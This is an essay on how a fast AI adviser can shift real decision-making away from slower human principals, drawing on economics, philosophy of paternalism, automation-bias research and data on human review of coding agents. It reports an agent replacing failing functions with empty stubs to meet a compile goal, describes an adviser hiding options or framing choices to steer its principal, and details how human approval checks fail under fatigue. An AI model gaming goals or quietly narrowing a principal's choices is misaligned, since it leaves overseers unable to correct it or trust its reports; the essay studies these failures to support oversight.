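# How a fast AI should advise slower people without deciding for them

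## The problem of a fast adviser and a slow principal

An AI adviser is a system that prepares, recommends and sometimes carries out decisions for a person or group. Economists call that person or group the principal, meaning whoever has the right to decide and relies on someone else's work to do so. Most AI advisers today are used to write software, and smaller numbers are used in finance, sales and customer service. They reach conclusions far faster than the people who answer for the results can weigh them. This would be a problem even if all the advice were good, because a principal with the right to make every decision may have time to make only a few.

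### Two time scales

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in living things and machines), described this problem long before anyone had built such an adviser. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science*, Wiener (1960) argued against the common belief that people can always interfere with a machine because people made it. His argument applies even if the machine is no cleverer than its maker. Machines already act faster and more precisely than people over a limited range of work, so a person may understand what a machine is doing only after it has finished. People can still criticise the machine, but their criticism "may be ineffective until long after it is relevant".

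Wiener treated control as feedback. To steer something, a person needs the power to change its course and needs to learn in time that the course is wrong. He compared lacking the second to locomotor ataxia, a nervous disease in which the patient's muscles are sound but he can no longer sense his body's position, so he falls over. His industrial example is a bottle factory with a program that maximises output. The owner goes bankrupt with a huge stock of unsaleable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. He could have switched the program off, but he had no reason to until it was too late.

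His evidence was thin by present standards. It came mostly from checkers programs that could beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of learning, and he extended the lesson to business and war by analogy. He was also thinking chiefly of machines whose actions are fast and irrevocable. He advised people to be quite sure that the purpose they put into such a machine is the one they really want.

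An adviser that waits for approval cannot act ahead of its principal, but the difference in speed remains. The adviser's proposals pile up faster than the principal can review them, and most of what the principal knows about each one is what the adviser wrote about it. Wiener's comparison to a clever Greek slave with a duller Roman master fits this arrangement better than his bottle factory does. He supposed that the slave must often have directed the master's actions instead of obeying his wishes, even though the master had all the legal authority.

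### Formal and real authority

Economists later named and modeled this split. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) defines formal authority as the right to decide and real authority as effective control over decisions. Different people often hold the two. For example, shareholders have limited control over a company's board, the top executives may dominate the board, and the executives often rubber-stamp what the divisions propose.

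In their model a principal and a subordinate choose among several projects that look identical at first. Each can spend effort to find out what the projects are worth. The principal succeeds with probability E and the subordinate with probability e. If the principal finds out, she picks the project she likes best, worth B to her, whatever the subordinate recommends. If only the subordinate finds out, he recommends his own favourite, which is worth αB to her on average. The number α, between 0 and 1, measures how far their interests agree. She accepts his proposal, because choosing blind could land her with something much worse. Her expected payoff is therefore

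E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − g(E),

where g(E) is what it costs her to look into the matter. The first term covers the cases she decides herself, and the second covers the cases where she signs and he has decided.

How much should she look? She does best by investigating up to the point where

(1 − αe)·B = g′(E).

The left-hand side is what the principal gains from investigating a little more, and the right-hand side is what she gives up to do it. If her adviser shares her aims (α near 1) and nearly always finds the best option (e near 1), the left-hand side shrinks towards zero, and E shrinks with it. A sensible principal therefore stops checking. By the model's definitions, the adviser then holds nearly all the real authority, even though it has deceived no one and she still approves every decision.

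Overload also weakens the principal's control. In Aghion and Tirole's model, she has several subordinates, and the more attention she spends in total, the harder each further hour is to find. As she takes on more matters, she gives each one less attention. She "loses effective control and involuntarily endorses many suboptimal projects". Urgency also reduces her scrutiny. When a project is worth money only for a short time, each day of investigation uses up part of its value, so she investigates briefly, or not at all if she trusts the subordinate enough. Even without a crisis, getting involved late can weaken control. Outside members of a thesis jury who wait for the finished thesis before getting involved usually have to accept it.

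Some of this carries over to an AI adviser less well than it first appears. In the model, a busy boss is partly a good thing, because subordinates put in more effort when they expect to be overruled less often. Aghion and Tirole show that a well-run firm will always give its managers more work than looks efficient, as a credible promise to leave subordinates alone. But there is no obvious reason to think that an AI system searches less hard because its principal may overrule it. If it doesn't, a busy principal loses control without getting more effort in return.

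The other reservation concerns α. In the model, a principal whose adviser shares her aims loses almost nothing from the shift in control, because the model includes only payoffs and puts no value on making the decision oneself. But the model also assumes that she knows α, whereas a real principal has to estimate it, largely by checking the advice. If she has stopped checking because the adviser was good last year, she has also lost her main way of noticing that it is worse this year, or that her own needs have changed.

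Formal authority still has some value for a principal who knows little. Aghion and Tirole point out in a footnote that if one of the serious options would harm her, she can refuse to sign until the subordinate discloses enough to rule it out. So an overloaded principal can at least demand particular information before she signs, though how much this helps depends on whether she has time to read the answer.

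### How wide the gap is now

The best measurements come from software development, where agents (AI systems that can run code and use other tools) do much of their work. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) timed how long Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, works before it finishes, asks something or is interrupted. The median stretch was about 45 seconds. The longest stretches, about one in a thousand, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then shortened somewhat.

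Even a 45-second stretch of work can be hard to supervise, because the amount of work matters more than the time it takes. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 sessions up to April 2026, found that a single instruction led to an average of around ten actions, and sometimes more than a hundred, along with some 2,400 words of output. Most adults would need about ten minutes to read that. The 45 seconds is a median and the 2,400 words an average from a different sample, so they can't be combined into a precise rate. In the same study, an AI classifier sorted decisions into planning (what to do) and execution (how to do it). By its rough count, people made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions.

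Users may want that division, just as someone who hires a builder does not expect to choose the screws. But it leaves most of the choices to the adviser, and some that look like execution turn out to matter.

A software port from May 2026 shows both sides of this. Jarred Sumner, the creator of Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, wanted to move it from the programming language Zig to Rust. According to *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026), the original had 535,496 lines, and up to 64 copies of Claude, working at once under one engineer's supervision, finished the port in 11 days. The merged change added 1,009,272 lines, and at peak the copies wrote about 1,300 lines a minute. Sumner says at the top of his account that he works at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

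Careful human review is much slower. Kemerer and Paulk (2009), in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, analysed two sets of programs (371 and 246) by developers who inspected their own work under a fixed method. They found that 200 lines an hour or less was an effective rate, and that reviews at this rate caught more than half of the defects in code. At 200 lines an hour, one minute of the port's peak output would take six and a half hours to review. The million lines that landed would take about 5,000 hours, or two and a half years of full working days, while the 11 days contained 264 hours. The comparison is a little unfair, since a line-by-line translation is easier to check than new code, but even a reviewer working five times faster would need about 1,000 hours.

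Yet Sumner did not obviously lose control of the result. He spent about three hours working out with Claude how to translate patterns in the old language into the new one, and turned the outcome into a written guide. Two more copies of Claude then reviewed each piece of code, with instructions to find faults. A test suite with over a million checks compared the new program's behaviour with what users expected of the old one. Sumner watched the process, changed it when it went wrong, and read a good deal of the code himself. When he asked for every part to compile, Claude began replacing the functions that failed with empty stubs, the kind of literal obedience that worried Wiener. Sumner changed the instructions, and Claude stopped within hours.

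He reports 19 known regressions, all since fixed. One came from a small execution choice in a million lines of code, a stand-in value of 64 where the original had 2,048. This cut the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and users hit the limit in real projects.

The port succeeded because the old program already set an exact standard for the new one, so Sumner could state what he wanted in advance and have machines check nearly all of it. Few decisions outside software come with a million ready-made checks, so the port does not prove that the speed gap is harmless.

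Most software projects show less supervision than this. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which someone normally reviews before it is merged. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by AI agents in popular projects, and 84% had no recorded review or were reviewed only by other agents. Maintainers can read a change without leaving a comment, so the true share that no human read is lower by some unknown amount. Meanwhile, some employers set targets for output. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows a software company whose technology chief set out in June 2025 to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer.

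*The End of Code Review* (2026), a position paper, argues from the same imbalance that human review has become a dead end. As agents write code faster, the review queue grows, and reviews done under time pressure become a formality. This is close to what Aghion and Tirole's model predicts for an overloaded principal. The paper proposes letting agents do the reviewing. That may well work for finding faults against a known standard, but it helps much less when part of the reviewer's job is to say what the organisation wants.

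People do adapt. Anthropic found that new users of Claude Code let it run without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for users with 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic's interpretation, which seems plausible, is that people shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in. But the interruption rate doesn't measure whether people step in at the moments that matter, and the data come from one company's product, which people use overwhelmingly for software.

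### The hospital purchasing manager

Suppose a hospital's purchasing manager works with an AI adviser that handles supplies. Each day the adviser reaches 240 decision points, such as whether to renew a contract for gloves, which catheter to accept while the usual one is out of stock, or whether to pay extra for delivery before a holiday weekend. The manager has formal authority over all 240, but only 40 minutes a day to spend on them. A careful decision takes her 4 minutes, so she can consider 10 properly. If she divides her time equally, each decision gets ten seconds, enough to read a product name and a price. Considering all of them carefully would take 16 hours a day.

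Suppose the adviser's recommendation matches what she would choose on reflection 95 times in 100. That leaves 12 mismatches a day. If she chooses 10 questions at random to consider carefully, she can expect to come across one mismatch every two days. If she spends ten seconds on every question, she will see all 12 mismatches, but probably too briefly to recognise them. To do better, somebody has to pick out the questions that most need her attention, and only the adviser has looked at all 240.

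Control can shift here from the manager to the adviser without anyone intending it. Before the manager decides anything, the adviser or its designer has to settle when to ask, how to group the questions, which options to show, and what happens if she doesn't answer. These choices influence the outcome, and they can't be avoided, because even asking questions in the order they arrive is a choice about when to ask. Later sections first cover the line between advice and paternalism, which means substituting one's own judgment for a person's for that person's good, and how to measure how much review someone can give. They then discuss the four choices in the order listed above.

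The adviser defers when it leaves a decision to the manager instead of acting on its own judgment, and it holds when it also takes no action until she replies. Her answer is less useful if she has little time to look into the question. If the adviser asks about the substitute catheter at nine in the morning, she has time to ring the ward, but if it asks at five to five and the supplier closes at five, she can do little except agree.

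A batch is a set of questions that reaches her together at a chosen time. If a batch contains thirty routine renewals with one change of supplier in the middle, she may well approve it as a whole, particularly late in the day, when approval fatigue (the fall in attention as a person answers many requests) has set in. She might have spent her four minutes on the change of supplier if it had come first or alone.

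Her choice set is the available options that she sees. Eleven firms might sell a suitable infusion pump, and the adviser shows her three. If the nurses prefer one of the other eight, she can't choose it unless she already knows it exists. Coding agents routinely select the options a user sees. In Anthropic's data, the most common reason Claude Code stopped on its own, at 35% of those stops, was to offer the user a choice between approaches it had proposed.

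Finally, the default action is what happens if she doesn't answer by the deadline. She can properly consider only 10 questions in 240, so the default may govern most of the hospital's purchasing. If orders go ahead without her answer, the adviser's recommendations become purchases. If orders wait for her answer, stock runs down while the queue grows, and by the end of the week she is under pressure to approve the whole queue without considering each order. She can reduce these problems in advance with a standing rule, which is a permission or limit for a whole class of decisions, such as automatic renewal for gloves below a certain price. Or she can ask for a veto window, a period in which she can still stop or reverse an order the adviser has announced, though this also uses some of her 40 minutes.

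## Telling advice from deciding for someone

The hospital manager's adviser is there to influence her purchases, so she can't object to it for that alone. The designer needs to know which kinds of influence leave the decision with her. Philosophers have long debated a related question in their work on paternalism, which mostly concerns doctors, friends and governments, and much of what they say also applies to software.

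### Four kinds of influence

*Between Reason and Coercion* (Blumenthal-Barby, 2012) describes the three kinds of influence that bioethicists usually distinguish: rational persuasion, which uses reason and argument; coercion, which uses threats that a person cannot resist; and manipulation, which is everything in between. Writers on paternalism add substitution of judgment, in which one person replaces another's judgment with their own on a matter that the other person has the right to decide.

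An adviser could influence the invented purchasing manager in all four ways while she buys infusion pumps. It persuades her rationally if it tells her that one pump had half as many faults as its rival on the hospital's own wards, and she chooses it for that reason. It manipulates her if it lists its favourite beside an absurdly expensive model so that the favourite looks cheap. It coerces her if it stops processing her other urgent orders until she signs. It substitutes its judgment for hers if it drops the rival from the list because it predicts that she would give too much weight to the low price. She can then choose freely among the remaining pumps, but she doesn't know that the adviser has already made the more important decision to exclude the rival.

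A designer can't assume that rational persuasion is safe. Under the strict definition in Mitchell and Douglas's *Wrongful Rational Persuasion Online* (2024), A rationally persuades B to adopt an attitude if A brings B to adopt it solely by giving B reasons, B adopts it because B recognises those reasons, and A intends all of this. The reasons must be facts that really count in favour of the attitude, and A must state them openly.

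Even this strict definition allows deceit. In one of their examples, Daphne knows that the corner shop has closed unexpectedly, but she wants Charles to think it is open. She tells him that it normally opens at this time of day, that this matches the hours in the window, and that nobody he has met today mentioned a closure. These statements are all true, and they all support the false conclusion that the shop is open. An adviser would do the same if it truthfully told the manager that a supplier had delivered on time for three years, but left out that the supplier's haulage firm went bankrupt yesterday. Checking whether each of the adviser's statements is true would not catch this, so somebody also has to check what it omits.

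### Whose decision it is

Most of the debate starts from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). Mill held that others may use force against an adult only to prevent harm to someone else, not for the adult's own good. Cholbi (2016) points out that Mill ruled out compulsion and control but allowed people to reason with, persuade or entreat someone.

Mill thought a bystander may pull a man back from an unsafe bridge if there is no time to warn him, because the man doesn't want to fall into the river. But if the bridge is merely risky, only the man can judge whether the crossing is worth it, so the bystander should warn him and let him decide.

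The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg called the idea behind this exception soft paternalism. Gerald Dworkin's *Paternalism* entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that a soft paternalist holds the man back only to find out whether he knows about the bridge. If he knows and still wants to cross, he may. A hard paternalist would sometimes stop him even then. Suppose the manager orders 4,000 boxes of gloves when she normally orders 400. A soft paternalist adviser would pause the order and ask whether she meant it. A hard paternalist adviser might cut the order to 400 even after she confirmed it.

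Dworkin also separates mistakes about facts from mistakes about values. A man who jumps from a window because he believes he will float is mistaken about the facts, while one who jumps because he thinks spontaneity is important is not. What Dworkin calls weak paternalism lets us restrain only the first. Similarly, if the manager pays more for a local supplier because she wrongly thinks it delivers faster, the adviser should correct her. If she pays more because she wants the local firm to survive, the adviser can tell her what this costs, but it has no factual error to correct.

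According to Dworkin, X acts paternalistically towards Y if X interferes with Y's liberty or autonomy without Y's consent and only because X believes this will improve Y's welfare or otherwise promote Y's interests, values or good. Withholding information that Y has a right to have counts as interference, so hiding a pump from the hospital manager can meet the definition. But the manager buys on behalf of patients, who get most of the benefit and suffer most of the harm. An adviser that hides a pump for the patients' sake isn't acting for the manager's good, so it isn't being paternalistic in Dworkin's sense, yet it has still taken the choice away from her.

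Seana Shiffrin, a philosopher of law, offers an account that fits better. She thinks the wrong lies in substituting your judgment for another person's, on a matter within that person's legitimate control, because you think your judgment is superior. The aim need not be the other person's good. *Identity Threat*, an essay from the London School of Economics, illustrates her view with two women, Tina and Ursula. Tina is the better judge of where Ursula should study, and she tilts the choice toward what she thinks best. Ursula can admit that Tina knows more about universities and still deny that this entitles Tina to guide a choice that mainly concerns Ursula.

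An AI adviser may well be in Tina's position, with better judgment than its principal about catheters or freight prices. On Shiffrin's account, this gives it a reason to speak up but no right to decide. Her account refers to what the paternalist believes, and it is hard to say what software believes. A designer can avoid that question by checking the AI for rules or learned habits that remove an option because the principal would probably make the mistake of choosing it.

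### What people say they want to keep

Formal authority determines which decisions are the manager's, but she may want to keep fewer of them, or different ones. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI before. Each person judged nine of 45 tasks, one from each of nine areas of life. The main question was how much of the task the person would want an AI system to do if it could do all of it. People chose "the entire amount" in 15% of the judgments and "none" in 16%. On a scale from 0 to 4, the average was 2.40 for travel, 2.37 for communication, 1.96 for work tasks and 1.51 for mental health and emotional support.

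The survey only partly supports the idea that people are less willing to delegate what matters most to them. People were clearly reluctant to hand over emotional support. But once Wheeler and colleagues adjusted for the area of life and other factors, people were no less willing to delegate a task that affected their own long-term well-being or identity, or the well-being of people they cared about. Trust in the AI mattered far more. Each extra point of trust, on a five-point scale, went with almost half a point more delegation. A designer who assumes that principals will keep the high-stakes decisions for themselves could be wrong, especially about principals who trust the adviser.

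Wheeler and colleagues also asked people to describe how they would like the AI to do the task. They conclude that people prefer "bounded autonomy", in which the AI does much of the work while the person keeps control of the important steps. One respondent wanted an agent to find suitable times but "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". The numbers support this conclusion less firmly than the quotations do. People explicitly kept review, approval or the final say in only 8.8% of the 2,156 usable answers, while they asked the AI to carry out the task itself in 48%.

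The other 91% may still want the final say. The question didn't mention control, and people may have taken it for granted. Those who wanted no AI involvement weren't asked. The tasks were also hypothetical, and none resembled hospital purchasing. The safest assumption for a designer is that principals often won't mention the final say in their instructions, so the adviser shouldn't treat their silence as giving it up.

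### Good reasons that come too early

George Tsai argues in *Rational Persuasion as Paternalism* (2014) that a person can give a listener good reasons, honestly and completely, and still treat them paternalistically. He gives three conditions, which Fleisje quotes in *Paternalistic persuasion* (2023): the speaker acts from distrust and concern, conveys that the listener can't find or weigh the reasons well enough alone, and closes off an opportunity for the listener to engage with the reasons independently.

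Timing matters because advice given too early can take away someone's chance to think for themselves. Mitchell and Douglas give the example of Bertha, who has just discovered an unplanned pregnancy and has time to think about what to do. Alice, an acquaintance, immediately tells her which option to choose and gives excellent reasons. Following Tsai, they argue that Alice should have waited until Bertha asked, or at least until she had had time to think. By speaking at once, Alice makes it harder for Bertha to have what Tsai calls a "purer, more direct engagement with the reasons". She also decides when Bertha has to start thinking, though Bertha might have preferred to let the news sink in first. Good philosophy teachers hold back their opinions at first for similar reasons. Advice can also come too late. If Bertha has already decided and begun to act, Alice implies by her arguments that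 Bertha chose badly, and may leave her doubting her ability to choose at all.

An AI adviser is nearly always in Alice's position, having reached a conclusion before its principal has read the question. Whether it therefore wrongs her 240 times a day depends partly on Tsai's conditions about distrust and insult, which apply weakly at best. Tsai wrote mainly about friends and spouses, and Fleisje argues that distrust poorly describes the attitude even of doctors, who usually know more medicine than their patients and whose patients need help with the reasoning. A manager who has asked for recommendations has little reason to feel insulted by them.

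The lost opportunity, by contrast, doesn't depend on anyone's motives. If every question comes with a recommendation attached, the manager never finds out what she would have thought without it. For most decisions, such as the glove renewals, she loses nothing, because she would never have thought about them at all. The loss matters for the few she considers properly, especially when the answer depends on how she weighs things. For example, putting every ward on the same brand of pump would make training easier and spare parts cheaper, but it would leave the hospital dependent on one firm. The adviser always speaks first, and that alone could sway her decision. *Toxic online environments are what makes rational persuasion* (2024), a reply to Mitchell and Douglas, observes that when people can't judge how strong the competing reasons are, something as minor as who speaks first can tip the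 choice.

Philosophers who accept part of Tsai's conclusion disagree about the explanation, and their disagreement affects how an adviser should act. *Rational Persuasion, Paternalism, and Respect* argues that unwelcome persuasion is wrong because it goes against the person's will. On that view, an adviser can give its recommendation straight away to a manager who asks for it, but it wrongs a manager who has asked for time to think first if it interrupts, however good its reasons. Writing about moral questions in *The Ethics of Persuasion*, Galley (2026) treats offering reasons as an essential way of recognising that someone can reason. If that holds more widely, an adviser would also need to justify withholding its arguments.

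The explanation based on her will seems the better guide here because a designer can act on it. The adviser can ask the manager which kinds of decision she wants to think about before hearing a recommendation. For those, it can show her the facts and give its recommendation only when she asks. Doing this for every decision would use up her 40 minutes on matters where she has no view to protect.

How an adviser responds to a refusal deserves as much care as when it gives the advice. Fleisje examined about 200 recorded consultations at a Norwegian hospital and found ten in which the patient was reluctant to follow the doctor's suggestion. In one, a man facing a kidney stone operation wanted a general anaesthetic because he dreaded both the needle for a spinal block and being awake. The doctor explained why she preferred the spinal block. He still wanted the general anaesthetic, but she kept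 arguing until he hesitantly agreed. Fleisje distinguishes convincing a patient, which changes what he wants, from persuading him, which she defines narrowly as getting his consent while his preference stays the same. Fleisje counts persuading as paternalistic because the doctor refuses to treat the patient's preference as decisive.

An AI adviser can bring back a rejected proposal every morning with a new argument and almost no effort, whereas a doctor eventually has to see the next patient. Each refusal takes some of the manager's attention. If she finally approves the proposal to make the questions stop, she hasn't changed her mind, and the adviser has made refusing tiring without ever threatening her.

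### Arranging the options

Some influence involves no argument. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein call a way of presenting options a nudge if it predictably changes behaviour without forbidding any option or significantly changing economic incentives. A cafeteria that puts salad at eye level nudges its customers, and so does an employer who enrols staff in a pension unless they opt out. Thaler and Sunstein defend nudging partly by arguing that it is unavoidable. The cafeteria has to arrange the food somehow, and any arrangement will lead people to pick some dishes more than others. An adviser recommending pumps likewise has to list one of them first.

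Hausman and Welch (2010) accept that choices nobody has shaped can be just as flawed as shaped ones, but they object to deliberate shaping because it "still imposes the will of one agent on another" (quoted in Collins, *Do nudges diminish autonomy?*). They also concede that people who think they are arguing rationally may succeed because of a soft smile or an air of authority. Still, they think trying to persuade someone is very different in aim and attitude from trying to shape her choice.

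In his entry, Dworkin raises the natural reply by asking whether students' choices would be any more autonomous if a cafeteria manager placed the food at random and it happened to land exactly where a nudger would have put it. The influence on them would be the same. A writer in The Philosophers' Magazine goes further and argues that both critics and defenders of nudging misunderstand how minds work, and that a nudge need not be manipulative or disrespectful.

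For an adviser, the argument that nudging is unavoidable only shows that the list must have some order. The adviser doesn't have to pick the order that will lead to a particular purchase. It could sort by price, or by any rule the manager chooses. If she asks it to put the best option first, ranking by its own judgment helps her, as long as she knows that is how the list is ordered. *The Power to Nudge* describes the worry about government nudging as one of uncontrolled power, because people may have no way to control how a government nudges them. A purchasing manager can have that control if the designer shows her the sorting rule and lets her change it.

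Disclosure helps, though it comes in degrees. Dworkin notes that cafeteria customers can see where the salad is without knowing that someone put it there to change what they eat, whereas a cigarette warning makes its purpose obvious. The fullest disclosure would also explain why the nudge works, such as that people tend to leave defaults alone. An adviser could say all of this in one line, but the manager may still be influenced. Dworkin cites a study of end-of-life care in which a default kept its effect after people learned about it. He suggests a more demanding standard, under which a nudge limits someone's autonomy if, on learning of it, she would reject the influence and it would stop working on her.

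Thaler and Sunstein say that nudges should steer people towards what they themselves want. By this they mean a person's "purified" preferences, which are her preferences with the errors removed. Hausman, in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*, doubts that this gives a usable target, because behavioural economists have found that people don't have a stable ranking of their options to purify. The same problem affects the invented hospital, where the figure of 95 matches in 100 depends on there always being something the manager would choose on reflection. For the single brand of pump, there may be no such choice until she has thought about it, and her conclusion may depend on how the adviser puts the question. In that case, an adviser that claimed to know her answer already would be making it up.

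### The case for overriding

An adviser may not always need to wait for the principal. The case for acting without her is strongest when the harm would be grave, there is no time to ask, and she would agree if she could. Tsai notes in *Paternalism and Intimate Relationships* that most discussions of justified paternalism consider how much the person stands to lose and how far something impairs her capacity to act voluntarily. Some philosophers would also allow intervention outside emergencies. Jonathan Glover, quoted in Pope's *A New Normative Defense of Hard Paternalism*, thought that stronger pressure is justified after persuasion fails if the risks are far enough out of proportion to the benefits.

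Suppose a manufacturer recalls a contaminated intravenous fluid at two in the morning. A delivery of it is due to leave the hospital's depot for the wards at twenty past two, and the manager isn't answering her phone. An adviser that stops the delivery acts like Mill's bystander at the bridge. It does what she almost certainly wants, and she can reverse it when she wakes. Patients are also in danger, so even Mill's general rule would allow the intervention. The manager would be horrified to learn that the adviser had let the delivery go because the decision was hers.

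Dworkin describes a view on which paternalism is justified when we would all agree to it, given suitable knowledge and motives. For example, people who know they are prone to depression might agree to short-term measures against suicide. The manager can give actual consent in advance by setting a standing rule that the adviser may stop any delivery under recall. If nobody thought of the rule in time, the adviser can still ask her afterwards. *The Duty Against Paternalism* argues that only consent can justify intervening in someone's life, but that the consent may come after the intervention. A designer should treat relying on later consent as a risk the adviser takes, because the manager may say no, and nobody can check a claim that she would have agreed at the time the adviser acts.

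A harder argument for overriding her applies even when there is no emergency. If the adviser really is better at purchasing, every mistake it allows her to make harms patients, and it is fair to ask why she should decide at all. She should decide because the hospital has made her accountable for these purchases, and because the adviser's superiority is an estimate that people need to be able to check. These reasons are stronger here than Mill's, that a person's way of arranging his life is best "because it is his own mode", since people rarely express their individuality by buying catheters for a hospital. If the evidence is strong for some class of purchases, the hospital can openly hand that class over to the adviser, but the adviser shouldn't take it over one order at a time by leaving options off lists.

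### Four tests

These arguments give a designer four questions to ask about any decision in which the adviser had a part:

1. Could the principal have learned what was left out?
2. Could she have refused without penalty?
3. Could she have taken longer?
4. Could she have reached a different result?

The question about omissions covers Daphne's kind of honesty and the missing pump. The question about penalties covers threats and proposals that keep coming back until she gives in. The question about taking longer protects the chance to think, which was Tsai's concern. The question about reaching a different result covers the adviser substituting its judgment for the principal's, because a principal who can only say no to what the adviser offers has little more than a veto. Help that passes all four is non-coercive, meaning that the principal can understand, refuse and choose otherwise without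 the helper penalizing them.

"Could" has to mean within the time and attention she has. A manager with four minutes can't learn what the adviser left out from a link to a 300-page annex. Even on this strict reading, the tests measure only what was possible, and a principal who could easily choose differently may almost never do so. An order that goes ahead unless she objects may pass all four tests, and the default may still settle most of her purchases. The tests are therefore more reliable for detecting that an adviser has taken a decision away from her than for confirming that she made it.

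They can also conflict. Suppose that in the invented hospital the usual catheter becomes unavailable at ten to five, and the wards have two days' stock left. Only one firm can deliver a substitute in time, and it closes at five. If the adviser asks the manager at once, she can refuse at no cost, but she has only ten minutes to decide, which is too little time to ring the wards. If it also tells her about the six other catheters it considered, she may spend the ten minutes reading. The adviser could instead reserve the stock itself, subject to a $300 cancellation fee, and ask her in the morning. She would then have time to learn what she needs and talk to the nurses, but refusing would cost the hospital $300. The supplier would charge that fee, but only because the adviser chose to reserve the stock, so the adviser can't describe her refusal as free.

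The four tests don't determine which is better, because that depends on how much harm an unsuitable catheter could do and how much losing $300 matters to the hospital. The manager can settle it beforehand with a standing rule that lets the adviser reserve scarce clinical stock whenever cancelling costs less than, say, $500. If she hasn't, the adviser should ask her at ten to five whether she wants to pay for more time. She can answer that in ten minutes, and she still decides what the extra time is worth.

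## Measuring how much review a person can give

A manager with ten minutes to decide about a catheter may spend them thinking, or she may click "approve" without considering it. The adviser's log looks the same either way, so a designer has to measure something other than her approvals to find out how many decisions she really makes.

The approval rate is the easiest figure to collect, but on its own it reveals very little. Suppose that a principal would, on reflection, reject a share b of the adviser's proposals. In practice she refuses a share c of those bad proposals, and also a share f of the good ones. Her overall refusal rate r is then

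r = b·c + (1 − b)·f.

In the invented hospital, 5% of the proposals are mismatches, so b is 0.05. If the manager refuses 3% of all proposals, she may be catching 60% of the mismatches and letting every good proposal through, since 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.03. But she would also refuse 3% if she picked proposals to refuse at random, and then she would catch only 3% of the mismatches. The log shows about seven refusals a day in both cases. Her answers reflect judgment to the extent that c, the share of bad proposals she refuses, is larger than f, the share of good ones she refuses. To estimate that gap, somebody has to identify the bad proposals without relying on her answers.

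### Following bad advice and missing what nobody flagged

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion with too little checking, or to miss what the machine doesn't flag. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the experiments on it and found that it leads to errors of commission and omission. The manager makes an error of commission if the adviser recommends a catheter that doesn't fit the wards' connectors and she approves it. She makes an error of omission if a supplier's safety certificate lapses, the adviser doesn't mention it, and she doesn't check because she assumes the adviser would have told her.

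The equation covers only errors of commission. An omission leaves nothing in the log, because the adviser made no proposal for her to refuse. To count omissions, the hospital needs another record, such as complaints from the wards or a sample of contracts that somebody checks from scratch.

Parasuraman and Manzey trace both errors partly to attention. People check a machine less when manual tasks compete for their attention. Both experts and beginners do this, and simple practice doesn't prevent it. A manager who signs orders between phone calls from the wards is working in the conditions that produce complacency, even if she is conscientious.

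### Bainbridge's irony

Better machines can make the reviewer's job harder. Bainbridge (1983) explained why in *Ironies of Automation*, with process plants as her main example. Designers automate a plant partly because they think human operators are unreliable, then leave those operators the tasks they couldn't automate, usually watching the system and taking over when it fails. But both tasks depend on skills that people keep only by doing the work. Operators who ran a plant by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Operators who only watch lack that feel, and they have to take over just when something has gone wrong. The more advanced the system is, the more may depend on the operator, who has had less practice.

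Watching is also hard. Bainbridge cited experiments in which even highly motivated people couldn't keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little was happening. An alarm can replace the watcher, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working. Some plants required operators to keep a written log so that they would pay attention, but Bainbridge observed that people "can write down numbers without noticing what they are", and they can click "approve" in the same way.

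Bainbridge also argued that a person asked to check a computer's decisions has "an impossible task". If the computer decides faster than the operator and takes more into account, the operator can't confirm in real time that the computer is following its rules, and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. If the plant installed the computer because human judgment wasn't good enough, it is unclear how reliable the operator's judgment of those results is.

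The purchasing manager has one advantage: she knows things the adviser may not, such as which pump the nurses complain about. She can judge whether a purchase is what the hospital wants, but she is unlikely to be able to check in four minutes whether the adviser compared eleven suppliers correctly. Bainbridge thought that when a person must follow the details, the computer should use methods and a speed that the person can follow, even if this is less efficient.

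### A dangerous command among routine ones

A designer can estimate c directly by planting a bad proposal and recording who stops it. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, August 2026) describes such an experiment. In manual mode, Claude Code asks the user for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study, which took place in an environment built for it. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran.

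Only 143 of the testers, or 13.6%, stopped it. The rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which looks like approval fatigue. The hospital manager faces 240 requests a day.

With this many testers, chance alone would move the 13.6% by only about two points in either direction, so other doubts matter more. Anthropic was testing its own product, and it published the result to explain why it was replacing these prompts with an automated check, so a poor human score helped its case. The testers weren't working on their own projects and would have lost nothing if a command deleted something, which probably made them less careful. But they knew they were being evaluated, which usually makes people more careful. The fall from 17% to 5% also has another possible explanation. People who click through prompts without reading reach their fiftieth prompt sooner,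 so the late group may have contained more of them. Anthropic doesn't say how the vendor chose the moment for each tester.

It also doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless commands, which is f in the equation. The nearest substitute comes from ordinary use, where people refuse 3% of permission prompts. If the testers refused harmless commands at a similar rate, then after 50 prompts they were barely more likely to stop a dangerous command than a harmless one. The comparison is rough because the two groups did different work, but it suggests that the testers exercised very little judgment in their late approvals.

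By June 2026, about half of the active users of the agent's command-line version had written a rule letting it run some commands without asking them. Most of these rules were broad enough to allow practically anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission prompts turned off.

### Plans and single steps

By contrast, the same users reject 39% of the plans that the agent shows them for approval before it starts work. Anthropic says that users scrutinise plans more often, and the rejection rate might mean that they use their judgment on plans but approve everything else without thinking.

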